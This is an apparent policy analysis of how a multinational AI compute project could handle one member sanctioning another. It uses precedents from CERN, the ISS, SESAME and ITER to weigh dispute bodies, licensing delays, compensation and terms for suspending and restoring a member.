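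At first the act hardly affected NASA, because Russia had promised to carry American astronauts at its own expense until 2006. Then the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, and NASA grounded the remaining shuttles for more than two years. Even when they flew again, a shuttle could stay docked for only about two weeks, while a Russian Soyuz capsule could stay for six months and serve as a lifeboat. Once the free seats ran out, Americans could not live on the station for long unless NASA paid Russia, and the act made that payment illegal.

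In November 2005 Congress changed the law, without waiting for a certification, to allow payments needed for the station until the start of 2012. It extended the deadline to July 2016 in 2008, as the shuttle's retirement approached, and to the end of 2020 in January 2013. The general rule against paying Russia remained law throughout. By late 2019 NASA had bought 70 seats for about $3.9 billion, and the price per seat had risen from about $21 million to $86 million. NASA depended on Russia for seats until SpaceX began carrying its crews in 2020.

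Congress granted the exceptions to protect an American programme, because American astronauts had no other way to reach the station, though Russia gained a great deal of money from them. Each exception had an end date, so NASA had to ask again every few years, and Russia could raise its price because it knew NASA had no alternative.

### Export controls and the station after 2022

American export controls affected even friendly partners. The space station agreement requires the partner governments and their space agencies to share technical data, with some qualifications, but contractors do much of the work. Under the American arms-export rules that then covered most spacecraft, a contractor's engineers needed an agreement approved by the State Department before they could discuss technical details with foreign colleagues. In 2007 a safety task force set up at Congress's request warned that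 these rules severely hampered the people operating the station. It recommended an exemption so that contractors could talk to the partners directly.

The United States moved the station to the Commerce Department's less strict control list in 2014, 16 years after the first module went into orbit. The safety task force's complaint may be the most useful part of the station's history for an AI project. Companies would probably employ many of the engineers who run the machines in B, and a permission that covers only government staff would leave those engineers unable to discuss a fault with colleagues from D.

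After the 2022 invasion, American licensing officers refused most exports to Russia but considered applications for government space cooperation case by case. EU rules let national authorities license exports for intergovernmental space programmes. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to exchange seats without payment. An American flew on a Soyuz that September and a Russian on a SpaceX capsule in October. Under this arrangement, each side still has someone on board who can operate its part of the station if one type of capsule is grounded. The station has relied mainly on the Russian part to stay in orbit, while the American solar panels supply most of the power.

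The exchanges continued into 2026, and in February a Russian cosmonaut flew to the station with a SpaceX crew. Russia has committed to the station until 2028, and the other partners until 2030. Drafters of an AI charter should not assume that such barter escapes a ban, because the American law of 2000 treated payments in kind like payments in cash.

### SESAME and Iran's contribution

SESAME is a synchrotron, a machine that uses fast-moving electrons to produce intense light, mainly X-rays. Scientists use the light to examine proteins, materials or archaeological finds. UNESCO helped found SESAME on CERN's model. Its members include Iran, Israel, Jordan, Egypt, Pakistan, Turkey, Cyprus and the Palestinian Authority, several of which have no diplomatic relations with one another.

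In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged 5 million dollars to help finish the SESAME machine, which cost roughly 100 million. Iran could not get its money to Jordan. Under an American law of December 2011, foreign banks could lose their accounts in the United States if they handled major transactions for Iran's central bank. In March 2012 the SWIFT payment network disconnected the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. Governments adopted these measures to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme, not to block SESAME, and no other member had asked Iran to leave. But the measures gave a Jordanian bank good reason to refuse the transfer.

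SESAME kept Iran as a member and looked for a way to receive Iran's money, but apparently did not find a dependable one. It finished the machine with outside help. The EU paid for magnets through CERN, Italy gave money for equipment, and the laboratory opened in May 2017. The 2015 nuclear agreement had lifted many of the sanctions by then, but large banks remained wary of Iranian business, and the United States restored its sanctions in 2018.

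Iran had a similar problem at the United Nations, where a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. Iran lost its vote in January 2021 and again in January 2022. Each time, South Korea restored it by paying enough of the arrears from Iranian money frozen in Seoul, with American consent. This worked because the money was already outside Iran and one government could authorise the whole payment. SESAME would have needed a similar pool of money and an official in Washington willing to spend time on a 5 million dollar payment.

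### Comparing the three cases

| | CERN and Russia | Space Station and Russia | SESAME and Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting measure | A Council decision, alongside sanctions on some goods | A US statute on payments; export controls | US and EU banking sanctions |
| Obligation at stake | A five-year cooperation agreement | Joint operation of the station | A pledge of 5 million dollars |
| Who decided | CERN's member states, by two thirds | The US Congress | In practice, the banks |
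| Dependence | CERN could replace most of Russia's share | Neither side could run the station alone | SESAME could open without the money |
| What the measure restricted | Money, goods and knowledge | Money to Russia; knowledge among all partners | Money |
| Outcome | Ended in November 2024 | Repeated exceptions | Iran stayed a member but could not reliably pay |

Legal form had the most effect at CERN, where the member states ended a renewable agreement without having to prove anything against Russia. If the AI project made C an associate on the same terms, two of its three full members, A, B and D, could vote to end C's agreement. A would need B or D to vote with it, and an abstention would not be enough. If renewal needed two votes, A could end the agreement by persuading one of the others to abstain. C should therefore insist on automatic renewal. It might refuse associate status altogether,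 because it would be paying 2 billion dollars, whereas Russia paid CERN 2.3 million francs a year for its part in the experiments.

CERN's slow exit would be hard for an AI project to copy. CERN had 33 months between the invasion and the end of the agreement, and used them to find people new jobs and pass on their work. In that time the AI project would finish two or three models, which A would not want C to have.

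Mutual dependence explains cooperation on the Space Station better than its treaty does. NASA got its exceptions because Americans needed the seats. By the same logic, A's parliament would be more likely to exempt B's site than C's computing time, and the exemption would probably have an end date. The project should ask for an exemption long enough to cover both the preparations for a training run and the run itself, or B will have to start work without knowing whether it can finish.

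Restrictions on money are the easiest to work around if the partners want to, since they can exchange services or let someone else pay. They are also the easiest to overlook, because a payment can fail to arrive without any decision by the partners. Nobody at SESAME had to vote on Iran's membership. If A's sanctions on C made banks nervous about the project's account, the banks might hold up even D's billion dollars. If the charter took votes away from members in arrears, D would then lose its votes over a dispute it had no part in.

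Goods and knowledge are harder to replace. CERN could pay for missing parts, but it needed a team of physicists to recover what the Russians knew about FT0.

Three famous projects are a poor basis for a general rule. Researchers know about them because they were large enough to survive or to make the news when they broke down. A laboratory that governments never founded because their lawyers foresaw sanctions would leave no record to study. The three cases also differ in treaty, dependence and type of flow all at once, so nobody can tell from them which of these mattered most.

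CERN's two votes come closer to a fair test, because the same Council voted under the same rule both times. It ended cooperation with Russia, then six months later kept working with JINR, a mostly Russian institute. JINR's separate legal status is the most likely reason, but the results differed by only four votes, and governments may have had other motives that the secret ballot hides. Mutual dependence does not reliably predict whether cooperation will continue either. In 2022 the European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that was nearly ready to launch and needed a Russian rocket and landing platform. The agency accepted a delay of about six years, while its astronauts kept working with Russians aboard the Space Station.

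## Settling who decides when obligations collide

CERN's member states voted on Russia's future there, but nobody voted on whether Iran's money could reach SESAME. Before A ever sanctions C, the members of the AI project should agree which matters they will decide by vote, which a tribunal will decide and which A will decide alone.

### Four questions with separate answers

The data centre in B needs a licence from A to keep serving C, and somebody must decide whether to grant it. Somebody must also decide whether A or B has breached the charter, whether any member should temporarily lose its votes or access, and who pays for the computing time C misses. A's licensing office may be right to refuse the licence under A's law, yet A may still have breached the charter and owe money, while keeping its seat.

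If one body answered all four questions, A would have to trust it with national security just to settle a bill. A would probably refuse, and C would then have no ruling even on the bill. With separate bodies, A can keep the decision on licences, which it will never give up, and hand over some of the other decisions.

If the charter doesn't say who decides when obligations collide, A's licensing office decides first. It writes to the company that runs the machines in B, whose lawyers look up the penalties, and the company closes the accounts of C's researchers the same day. A vote by the project's council cannot replace a licence from A, because A could still prosecute the company.

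The same office often makes the final decision too. Only A can lift its sanctions, and by the time a tribunal finds that A was wrong, the other members may have trained a new model without C. A's own courts may offer little help. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

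### Seven possible deciders

| Decider | Speed | Binding force | Secret evidence | Likely to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Hours | Binds companies within A's reach, but not the other members | A shows it to nobody | Yes, because of A's penalties |
| The project's council | Days to months | Binds members within the council's powers | Members see what A chooses to share | Yes, on votes, budgets and access rules |
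| The director | Hours | Covers staff and the running of the site | As for the council | By staff, but not by A |
| A mediator | About three months under ITER's rules | None | A can confide in the mediator | Only if both sides want to settle |
| An arbitral tribunal | Weeks to years, as the charter provides | Binding if the members have consented | The charter can provide for a vetted expert | More for payments than for deliveries |
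| The ICJ | Weeks or months for an interim order, years for a judgment | Binding on states that have accepted its jurisdiction | No regular way to hide it from the other side | Uncertain |
| National courts | Days to years | Binding in their own country | Judges can often read it in private | Yes, in their own country |

Belfield expects the United States to make most decisions in an American-led project, while allies would be notified or consulted and could object or leave. He expects this because he finds that consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by funding each risk either deadlock or a vote that the US government loses. His forecast is realistic for a project in which one member controls the chips and could go on alone. But the threat to leave is weak if a departing member still owes its share of the construction cost, as it would under ITER's rules.

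A council knows the project well, but its members are governments that have other dealings with A. It may also meet too rarely. ITER's Council normally meets twice a year. One member or the director-general can request an extra session, but the Council decides whether to hold it. Under rules adopted in June 2023, the president of CERN's Council or any five member states can call an extraordinary session (CERN, 2023). A project with four members could let any one of them call a video meeting, to be held within two days.

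The director will probably be the only person on site who can decide what to do when A's letter arrives on a Friday evening. ITER's members have promised not to try to influence their director-general, who also obtains the site's permits, with French help where necessary. A director with similar powers could apply to A for a licence but could not overrule a refusal. The director could still limit the damage by preserving C's data and keeping C's accounts ready to reopen.

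Only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ, so the court couldn't hear a complaint by Russia against Euratom, or one by C against the project itself. It can act fairly quickly when it has jurisdiction. It issued its interim order on American sanctions less than three months after Iran sued in July 2018. But states don't always obey its orders. Russia continued its military operations in Ukraine after the court ordered it to suspend them in March 2022.

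Arbitration suits a project better because the members can choose the arbitrators, the deadlines and the rules on evidence. In a maritime boundary case between Guyana and Suriname that ended in 2007, the tribunal appointed an independent expert to review files that one side did not want the other to see. An AI charter could name such an expert in advance, with a security clearance that A accepts.

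A's own courts are the only ones on the list that could reliably make A's officials restore C's access. But they apply A's law, so they would help C mainly if an official had misread an exemption or gone beyond the statute. Individuals can also use them more easily than foreign governments can. Three judges of the International Criminal Court are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them and the underlying executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

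### What immunity covers

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts and officials, which could limit A's ability to enforce its law against the project. ITER Organization's *Independence* says that ITER's immunities are meant to prevent pressure or control by any member or government. Under ITER's published privileges agreement, nobody may search ITER's premises or seize its property, wherever the property is. The property is also immune from "any form of administrative or provisional judicial constraint", with exceptions for cases such as car accidents. If one of the six parties to that agreement froze ITER's bank account, ITER would have a good argument that the freeze was unlawful.

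Staff have immunity too. They can't be taken to court over what they do or write in their official work, even after they leave and even in their own country. An AI project with the same rule could protect an engineer who is a citizen of A and kept helping C's researchers as part of the job, provided that A had accepted the rule and the council did not waive the immunity.

International organisations have weaker protection in the United States, which relies on its own statute. The president can limit an organisation's immunities under that statute by executive order. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the statute gives these organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally doesn't cover lawsuits over commercial activity.

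Immunity also covers only the organisation and its staff, not a chip maker, a bank or a member state, all of which fear A's penalties more than they need the project's business. If A forbids its companies to sell to the project, it restricts those companies without affecting the project's own property.

In October 2026 the United States, which has never joined the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on the court itself over investigations into Americans and American allies. Quell (2026) reported in *'Piece by piece'* that the sanctions cut the court off from US dollars, American financial services and technology companies. American companies and individuals have six months to end their business with it. The court keeps its building, files and immunity in the Netherlands, but the Dutch government cannot permit an American software firm to serve it.

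Eight governments, including those of the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom, objected jointly. The EU could add these sanctions to its blocking statute. The Dutch foreign minister has called that the "nuclear option", while working with the European Commission to make sure it would be available quickly.

The AI project would be more exposed to sanctions than a court, which can in principle move to European software. If A imposed similar sanctions on the project, B would still have 100,000 chips in its building, but the project would lose the chipmaker's spare parts, software updates and engineers. A's promise not to sanction the project or its suppliers for work under the charter would therefore protect the project more than further immunity provisions would.

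### How ITER's members vote and settle disputes

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires unanimity for the most important decisions. These include choosing the director-general, setting the total budget, admitting members, dividing the cost among members, taking out loans, compensating people ITER has harmed and waiving immunity. On other matters the members must try to reach consensus, and if they fail they vote with weights that reflect their contributions. Euratom, as host, must also agree to any decision on complying with French safety and licensing law.

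The negotiators drafted the voting weights in 2006, and the European Commission described them that May. While ITER is under construction, Euratom has three votes and the other six members have one each, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. Once the reactor operates, Euratom will have six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision will then need 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States will together hold 12 votes but still need a fourth member's support.

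If the Council adopted these weights unchanged, the members whose governments have restricted trade with Russia can outvote it. Euratom, the United States, Japan and South Korea have exactly six votes during construction and would have 14 during operation. They could approve the annual budget or appoint senior staff over Russia's objection, but they couldn't raise Russia's share of the costs, which needs unanimity, or deny it information, because the agreement requires equal treatment. ITER Organization's *Governance* records that all seven members, including Russia, sent representatives to the Council's meeting in November 2025.

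The Council's listed powers do not include finding a member in breach of the agreement or suspending a member. Disputes over an alleged breach fall under Article 25, which starts with consultation. If that fails, either side can ask the Council's chair to mediate. If the chair comes from one of the disputing members, a representative of a member outside the dispute mediates instead. The mediator must convene a meeting within 30 days of the request and conclude it within another 60. The mediator then reports immediately with a recommendation, after consulting the members outside the dispute.

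The procedure can therefore take 90 days, not counting the consultation, and the recommendation is not binding. Arbitration or any other binding procedure requires the consent of both sides. The mediator may also not be very neutral. For example, if Russia complained only about Euratom, an American representative could mediate, although the United States has its own sanctions on Russia.

ITER's staff and contractors have less at stake than its members but better remedies. According to ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes*, a dismissed engineer can go to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and a contractor can go to arbitration, for instance under the International Chamber of Commerce. A member that has contributed more than a billion euros cannot get a binding ruling on its rights, although a supplier can get one on an unpaid invoice. If ITER fails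 to pay, however, the supplier cannot claim the money from the members, because the agreement does not make them liable for ITER's obligations.

If the four members of the AI project copied these rules, A would decide on the licence, and nobody could rule on a breach or suspend a member without everyone's consent. C would bear its own loss, because A could veto any change in the cost shares.

### Vetoes in a draft agreement on superintelligence

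Vetoes carry even more weight in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the largest training runs until developers can manage the risks. The treaty would restrict AI development, whereas a joint project would pursue it, but both must settle who rules on a breach when the most powerful members may have committed it.

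When obligations collide, the treaty leaves the decision to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and each of its members can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus, so the other parties could be bound by changes they opposed.

The draft sets short deadlines for the first steps of a dispute but none for the Executive Council's ruling. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Council, which can order more monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

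If Japan accused China, China could block the finding, but Japan would have no vote if China accused it. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They are probably right that neither government would accept less. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its security.

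In a joint project, equal vetoes would help A more than C. A veto preserves the existing situation, and once A has acted, C has no access. A can then block any ruling against itself, and C gains little from being able to block its own suspension, which A no longer needs. Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52 per cent of the votes would go further than a veto, since the American government could also pass its own proposals on any matter decided by simple majority.

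The draft allows the head of the technical body to change certain limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This would be worth copying in an AI project, where the director could have the same power to pause one member's access to one model. C would then know that the pause would end on a fixed date if the council failed to agree, and A would have to persuade the other members to extend it.

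### Leaving the disputing members out of the vote

A council could decide on suspensions without the votes of the members in dispute. C couldn't veto its own suspension, and if A cut C off, A couldn't block a decision to suspend its voting rights in response. The EU similarly excludes a member state from voting on whether to suspend that state's rights.

Excluding the parties to a dispute from the vote won't work on its own with only four members. If A and C are excluded, only B and D can vote. B outvotes D by 30 to 10 if votes follow payments, and they may tie if each has one vote. B is also not neutral, because its data centre closed C's accounts. If C complains about B as well, D decides alone. Even ITER would have trouble, since excluding Russia and every member that has restricted trade with it would leave only China and India.

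The four members could unanimously choose two independent people when they sign the charter, and let them decide together with D. Otherwise, a friendly government can protect the accused member. After the EU opened its procedure against Poland in 2017, Hungary promised to block any penalty. It could do so because the decisive step required all the other governments to agree.

A would object that no sovereign state can let others judge its conduct while it is excluded from the vote, especially others who face none of the danger. The best reply is that the vote covers only what the project itself grants, such as voting rights, posts and computing time. Whatever the result, A doesn't have to issue a licence. The rule also helps A if C uses a model for military purposes, because C could not veto its own suspension.

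### Fast arbitration of compensation only

A tribunal could decide only what C has lost. The members would accept its jurisdiction in the charter, so A couldn't refuse to appear, and they would appoint three arbitrators before any dispute arose. British law gives adjudicators of construction disputes 28 days to decide, and the losing side must pay before it contests the decision. The same period would suit an AI project.

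The arbitrators would not ask why A refused the licence, so A would not have to reveal any secrets. A and C would still disagree about how much compensation C is due. C pays about 167 million dollars a month for its fifth of the project, which includes research results and copies of models as well as computing time. If similar chips rented for 3 dollars an hour each, replacing C's 20,000 chips would cost only about 44 million a month. C would claim 167 million and A would offer 44 million. The charter should therefore state how much of each payment buys computing time and how much buys everything else.

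C would receive most of an award as a reduction in its bill. To make sure that A pays its part, each member could leave a month's contribution on deposit. A's deposit of 333 million dollars would cover C's whole share for two months. After that, A would have to top up the deposit or lose some of its own computing time.

The objection on sovereignty grounds is that having to pay for security decisions would put pressure on A, and its ministers would hesitate to act against a real threat. But states already accept that they must pay for foreign property they take for a public purpose. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility also leave open a claim for material loss when a state has a valid excuse for breaking an obligation. A cap of, say, one year of C's payments would let A's finance ministry know the worst case before signing. A government can afford 2 billion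 dollars to act on a threat it thinks is serious, so if it finds the price too high, it may be acting for commercial reasons.

### An expert panel on the agreed list

Some disputes will be about whether an item belongs to a category in the charter's annex. Under the model clause on export controls, A has 10 days to decide on a licence for a spare part and 60 days for most other items. If a network switch fails and the only available replacement is a faster model, A may call it new equipment while B calls it a spare part. Two engineers and a former licensing official could settle this within a week.

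Governments are more likely to obey a panel like this than a court, because it makes narrow findings and accuses nobody of bad faith. Its evidence would mostly be technical specifications, which the manufacturer can share in confidence. The panel would be of little use when A bans all dealings with C, since the switch's category would then not matter.

The panel interprets the charter's annex, which all four members wrote, and not A's control list, which A could insist that only its own officials may interpret. A could also object that an exporter might use the panel's finding as a defence in A's courts, so the charter can state that the panel's findings have no effect on A's law. If A's office classifies the switch differently, A can still take 60 days, but it will have missed the charter's deadline.

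The members could also disagree about which questions are technical. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan assigns technical differences over their shared rivers to a neutral expert and legal disputes to a court of arbitration. In 2016 the two countries disagreed about which should hear a case on two Indian hydroelectric plants, and in 2022 the World Bank appointed both. An AI charter should let the panel decide within three days whether it has authority over a question, with no appeal.

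### A division of decisions for the four members

The members could combine these designs.

| Question | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Does A grant the licence? | A's licensing office | 60 days, or 10 for spare parts and safety information |
| Which category of the annex does the item belong to? | The expert panel | 7 days |
| How far do C's payments fall, and what does A owe the project? | The compensation tribunal | 28 days |
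| Does a member lose votes or access? | The director for up to 30 days, then D and the two independent members | 30 days |
| Has A or B breached the charter? | A full arbitral tribunal | One year |

The last question, whether a new control protects A's essential security interests, is the hardest to hand over to a tribunal. The model clause excuses a new control only if it does, and this limit means little if A is the only judge. A tribunal could apply a light test of good faith and plausibility, like the one WTO panels use. A vetted expert could read the secret file and tell the tribunal whether it supports A's account. If A failed the test, the tribunal could award C further damages but could not order A to issue a licence.

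The United States would probably reject even this, given its position at the WTO, and other chip suppliers might follow. The members could then drop the full tribunal and keep the other bodies, which don't need a finding of breach to do their work. C would get no ruling that A had wronged it, but its payments would still fall within a month.

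## Working through a collision from notice to settlement

Suppose A's sanctions on C take effect on 1 March of year three. They require a licence to give C computing time, chips, model weights or controlled technology, and they forbid A's banks and citizens from handling C's money. A's parliament has exempted only safety information and spare parts for B's site. The charter contains the model clause on export controls. The project's first AI model, finished in year two, is still in the segregated area at B's site, and every member is due a copy on 1 July.

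### The first day

By the evening of 1 March, the project's director and B's data centre need to know which flows the order forbids, which need a licence and which remain lawful. They can start from the list in the charter's annex.

| Flow | Position on 1 March | What to do that day |
|---|---|---|
| C's computing time | Needs a licence | Save running jobs, then pause C's accounts |
| Weights due on 1 July | Need a licence | Keep the model in the segregated area |
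| Chips on their way to C | Need a licence, unless the order spares shipments under way | Find out where each crate is |
| Payments through A's banks | Forbidden | Use the account at B's central bank |
| C's staff at the site | Lawful to employ; controlled technology needs a licence | Change what they can open and leave their contracts alone |
| Safety information and spare parts for the site | Lawful | Continue |

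They have to work from the order itself, because news reports can mislead. The American rule of November 2026 covers data centres anywhere that give significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries under American arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as restricting data centres in those countries. A host in Finland that relied on that report would have thought the rule did not apply to it. Details such as grace periods matter too, and Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule exempted, for 30 days, certain shipments already under way.

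B's staff should keep a copy of the order, a record of when it arrived, the usage logs for C's accounts and all correspondence with A's licensing office. The compensation tribunal will need the logs to count the hours C lost. The staff should also save C's data and unfinished training runs so that C can resume them later. Someone has to check all of this material for controlled technology before any of it is sent to C.

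The data centre will be tempted to stop more than the law requires, because A can prosecute it for stopping too little but not for stopping too much. A typical sign is a single email that closes the accounts of all citizens of C, including a physicist employed by a university in D, and cites no provision of the order. Regulators sometimes permit activity that a cautious operator would stop. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed its rules that they did not have to stop the ongoing use of chips already installed.

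### Pausing C or pausing the whole project

C's 20 per cent share gives it 20,000 chips, or 480,000 chip-hours a day, for which it pays about 5.5 million dollars a day. Pausing the whole project would idle all 100,000 chips, wasting 2.4 million chip-hours a day, for which the members pay about 27 million dollars. Even a three-day full stop, to change passwords and check which jobs C's engineers can reach, would waste 7.2 million chip-hours, as much as pausing C alone for 15 days.

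The director should therefore pause only C, unless nobody can separate C's access from everyone else's. For example, if C's engineers held the administrator passwords for the whole cluster, the director might have to stop everything for a few hours.

If A's order had a threshold like the American one, C could keep using about 750 Nvidia H100-class chips without a licence. That is less than 4 per cent of its share and far too few to train a frontier model, but C's researchers could still run smaller experiments.

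The other members will want the idle chips. Until A decides on the licence, the director should use them for common work such as safety testing and record the hours as owed to C. Dividing the chips among the other members in proportion to their payments would give half to A, which caused the pause.

### Applying for a licence

The charter gives the data centre 14 days to apply to A's licensing office, but the centre should apply on 1 March, using a draft prepared when the members signed. It should ask for C's continued access at B's site or, if A will not allow that, for permission to finish jobs already running and return C's data. American practice suggests that the second request has a better chance. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, in the last three quarters of 2025 the agency granted only 16 new licences to companies on its Entity List of restricted parties, and only in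 unusual situations such as winding down operations.

Both requests belong in one application. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* advises applicants for American sanctions licences to state any deadlines at the start and not to reapply just because the first application has gone unanswered.

Published waiting times vary widely. In the first quarter of 2026, British officials closed 66 per cent of standard applications in their newer licensing system within 20 working days, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). BIS reports an average of 62 days for 2025, when the US government shut down for 43 days, compared with 38 days in 2023.

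American exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* presents an early 2026 survey in which 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of companies surveyed in July had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent for one to two years.

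Each survey had only 31 respondents, and CSIS concedes that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. But BIS's average also has a weakness, because it leaves out pending applications, even those that have waited a year. In July 2026 a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS was holding even routine applications indefinitely. In the CSIS survey, firms that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. For a member under sanctions, 180 days is a more realistic assumption than 30.

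The table gives the chip-hours lost and the dollar cost for each wait. A 90-day wait loses 20,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 43.2 million chip-hours, and costs 90/365 of C's $2 billion, or $493 million. The last column divides the lost chip-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year to show how many extra chips C would need for a year to make up the loss.

| Wait | Where the figure comes from | Chip-hours C loses | C's payments for the period | Extra chips for a year |
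|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About what two thirds of British applicants can expect | 14.4 million | $164 million | 1,640 |
| 62 days | BIS's average for 2025 | 29.8 million | $340 million | 3,400 |
| 90 days | BIS's legal limit, and the length of ITER-style mediation | 43.2 million | $493 million | 4,930 |
| 180 days | Exceeded by the averages of 56 per cent of CSIS's respondents | 86.4 million | $986 million | 9,860 |

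According to CSIS, BIS has a legal limit of 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but the clock stops while the agency waits for the applicant to answer questions. A review can therefore take longer than 90 days, so B's data centre should answer any questions the same day if it can.

C may also need permission from the office that administers A's sanctions, and access would then have to wait for the slower office. In Export Compliance Daily's *Iranian Americans Facing OFAC Licensing Delays for Iran Property Sales* (2024), a law firm said some OFAC applicants had waited more than two years. Those applicants wanted to sell property in Iran, so their cases are only loosely comparable.

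Under the charter, if A's office has not answered by 30 April, 60 days after the application, the members treat the application as refused, and A must offer C a lawful substitute by 30 May.

If A grants a licence, the next danger is that work continues after it expires. OFAC advises applying for renewal 60 to 90 days before expiry. If A's office took 180 days to decide and its licences lasted six months, B would have to apply for renewal on the day the licence arrived. A pending renewal keeps the old licence in force only if A's law provides for it, though engineers may assume it always does. If B has a receipt for the renewal application but no current licence, the data centre may already be breaking A's law. B can prevent this by programming the access system to close C's accounts at the hour of expiry.

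### Holding C's payments

Over 90 days, C owes $493 million for a project that gives it almost nothing in return. If C stops paying, it falls into arrears and might lose its vote, but if it pays as usual, it may never get the money back. C should instead pay on the normal dates into the account at B's central bank, where neither C nor the project can use the money until they agree or the compensation tribunal rules. The members should treat C as fully paid up in the meantime.

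A's treasury should confirm that its order permits the account. Any project accountants who are citizens of A will have to leave the account to colleagues.

The tribunal has 28 days to decide how much to reduce C's payments. A would propose a rental price of 3 dollars per chip-hour, which values the 43.2 million lost chip-hours at about 130 million dollars and leaves C owing 363 million. If C can show that it also lost nearly everything else it was paying for, it owes almost nothing. At the same rental price, the reduction is 43 million out of 164 million dollars if the licence takes 30 days, and 259 million out of 986 million if it takes 180 days.

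The project lacks a fifth of its budget until the tribunal rules. If the charter requires a deposit from A, that deposit can cover the gap.

The members should agree the payment route in advance, as South Korea's two payments of Iran's United Nations dues from frozen Iranian funds show. The first time, Iran regained its vote only after a payment on 11 June 2021, about five months after losing it (The Iran Primer, *Flap Over Iran's U.N. Dues*). The second payment took eight days from Iran's request on 13 January 2022 (The Iran Primer, *South Korea Pays Iran's U.N. Dues*, 2022). American sanctions were still in force, but officials in Seoul, Washington and New York had already made such a payment once.

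If one of A's banks has already blocked an instalment, C can ask for its release, and the project probably can too. The American regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile allow anyone with an interest in a transaction to apply.

### Notice, mediation and substitutes

B should also notify the council on 1 March, and any member can call a video meeting for 3 March. The notice should cite the relevant provision in A's order, list the paused flows and give the date of the licence application. If the charter lets C skip consultation and request mediation on 1 March, the mediation would have to hold its first meeting by 31 March and end by 30 May under ITER's time limits.

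D would provide the mediator because it is the only member outside the dispute. The mediator should leave aside whether A was right to impose sanctions, since A will not lift them at D's request, and focus on what C receives in the meantime. If A grants a licence after 30 days, the parties will have little left to discuss except compensation. If the decision takes 180 days, the mediator will need terms that last at least until 28 August.

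Instead of the copy due on 1 July, A could offer C supervised use of the model at B's site. C's researchers would send the model questions and receive its answers, while B's staff logged the work and stopped any attempt to extract the weights. The arrangement could follow BIS's older opinions on remote use of software, which, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, applied only if the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. But the Commerce Department counted access alone as a transfer in its June 2026 order, so B should ask A to approve the arrangement in writing.

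Supervised use is worth less to C than a copy because C cannot adapt the model freely, B's staff can see C's queries, and A can end the arrangement. C should therefore accept supervised use for a fixed period and at a lower price.

D might make C a more generous offer: to take over C's 20,000 chips and run C's jobs under D's name. This would route C's share through an intermediary and could make D's staff liable under A's law. Similarly, Grigolli and Piacentini note that the EU's Russia sanctions forbid taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose object or effect is to circumvent them.

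In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to BIS, the three face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

D may lawfully buy part of C's unused share for its own research. The warning sign is a jump in D's use from 10,000 to 30,000 chips without any new payment or research programme, especially if the jobs use C's code or the results go to C.

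### Terms for suspension and return

By 30 May, the members could agree on the following terms.

> (1) The project suspends C's computing time and its copy of new weights until A licenses them. D and the two independent members review the suspension every 30 days. (2) C keeps its seat, its staff posts, its safety information and its vote on everything except the suspension. (3) Within five days of a licence, B reopens C's accounts with the data saved on 1 March. (4) C may choose either lower payments or extra computing time over the following year to make up for the hours it has lost, but not both. (5) If C has still not received delivery on 1 March of year four, it may leave under the charter.

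The fourth term becomes harder to honour the longer the suspension lasts. After a 90-day suspension, the other members could compensate C by giving up about 5,000 of their 80,000 chips for a year. After 180 days they would have to give up nearly 10,000, and they would probably prefer C to choose the money.

Officials who find these terms tiresome may treat the suspension as an expulsion by giving C's posts to other people, deleting its data to free storage or no longer sending it council papers. Any of these steps would make C's return harder, and C could reasonably claim that the project had removed it without a vote.

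C can make the opposite mistake by giving notice of withdrawal in anger. Suppose the AI project's financial year ends on 31 December and it has ITER's withdrawal rule without the ten-year wait, so that a member leaves at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, 12 to 24 months later. If C gives notice on 1 March of year three, it leaves 22 months later, at the end of year four, and about 3.7 billion dollars falls due in between.

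C can wait until 31 December of year three to give notice without delaying its exit, so it loses nothing by letting the mediation and the licence application finish first. If it gives notice even a day later, it has to stay until the end of year five and owes another 2 billion dollars. The charter's own exit, which C can use after twelve months without delivery, costs less.

### If A also stops new chips to B

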